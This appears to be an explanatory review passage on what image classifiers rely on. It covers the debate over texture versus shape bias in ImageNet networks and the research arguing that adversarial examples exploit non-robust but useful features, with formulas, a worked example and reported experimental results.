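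T / (S + T).

A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.49 on the new test, compared with 0.77 on the older images. The new test uses ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The network can therefore use either cue where that cue is distinctive. The result is weaker evidence about how it recognises dogs, whose fur and faces are both informative. When Kim and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to be more sensitive to both cues.

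Jiang and colleagues object that the method of Burgert and colleagues doesn't put the cues on a common scale. Shuffling might hurt a network more than smoothing simply because it destroys more of the information that separates the categories. To estimate this loss, they described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of colour and brightness changes at several scales. They then calculated

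J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories), damage = 1 − J_altered / J_original.

If J falls from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues compared blurred images with images warped as if printed on a rubber sheet. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested, including ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

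The comparison at equal damage is an improvement, but Jiang and colleagues also used different alterations. Blurring softens the contours of an eye or a nose along with the fur around it. Burgert and colleagues found that blurring left 66% of the shape measure, while the smoothing they used in the human comparison left 80%. Bending can leave an eye recognisable. The greater loss from blurring might therefore arise partly because the networks rely on small shapes. Jiang and colleagues caution that their conclusion depends on the alterations, networks, images and measurements they chose.

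When texture and shape cues conflict, many standard ImageNet classifiers follow texture much more often than people do. This part of the original claim is still supported, although training can reverse the preference and flaws in the images make the size of the difference uncertain. The broader claim, that these networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture, is still disputed. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since a dog's nostril is a local shape and thousands of hairs form a texture, but a small tuft of curly fur could count as either.

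### Patterns people cannot see

People can see texture and local shape, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers also use patterns that people can't see. Their evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are barely altered images that networks mislabel.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

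E[y f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if it still helps after the most harmful small change δ that the rules allow:

E[min_δ y f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 2,500 particular pixels are on average 0.01 brighter than a fixed level in photographs of cats and 0.01 darker in photographs of dogs. Each pixel also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A single pixel is little help, but the sum of the pixels' deviations from the fixed level averages +25 for cats and −25 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 12.5. The sign of this sum gives the right answer about 98% of the time. Darkening each pixel by 0.02, far less than its normal variation, moves the average for cats from +25 to −25.

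Real photographs are more complex, so Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in them. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, and used a trained network to find a small change that made the network label it "cat". They then added the altered photograph, labelled "cat", to a new training set. To a person, the whole set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

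In one version, each photograph got a new label chosen at random. In the other, every class had a fixed new label, so all the dogs might be labeled "cat". A network trained on the second version would call real dogs cats if it learned only from what people can see.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
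| Altered, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The changes to the CIFAR-10 images were tiny. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives their maximum total length as 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 numbers, that changes each by about 2 steps on the usual scale of 255. The altered dogs evidently contained patterns that also occur in real cats and help to identify them.

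The main objection is that the alterations may contain faint traces of visible features. Changing a dog to get the label "cat" could make it look slightly more like a cat, and a new network could learn from many such traces. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a simple classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 images using only ten features known to be robust. With random new labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on real photographs, so visible features explain some of the first result, and a more powerful classifier might find more. With fixed new labels, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The second result is therefore much stronger evidence for non-robust features, despite its lower accuracy.

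Another concern is that the new network may only be copying what the first network, which guided the alterations, had learned from correctly labelled photographs. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) largely accept this description. They reply that copying would be useless unless the first network's features also worked on real photographs, and that the experiment succeeds when the two networks have different architectures.

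Not all adversarial examples contain useful patterns. Nakkiran made alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same photographs. A new network trained on these altered images, with fixed new labels, classified less than 3% of real photographs correctly. When the experiment used ordinary alterations, larger than the originals, the figure was 24% to 33%. The first network evidently had some quirks of its own as well as features that other networks share. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say they never meant to claim that useful features explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both explanations and calls the examples without useful patterns "adversarial bugs".

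The experiment also doesn't show what the useful patterns are. They could be unrelated to anything people notice in an animal, such as a faint regularity in the pixels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are instead small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, in a form too faint to see in an altered photograph. If so, some non-robust features are fragments of parts that people name.
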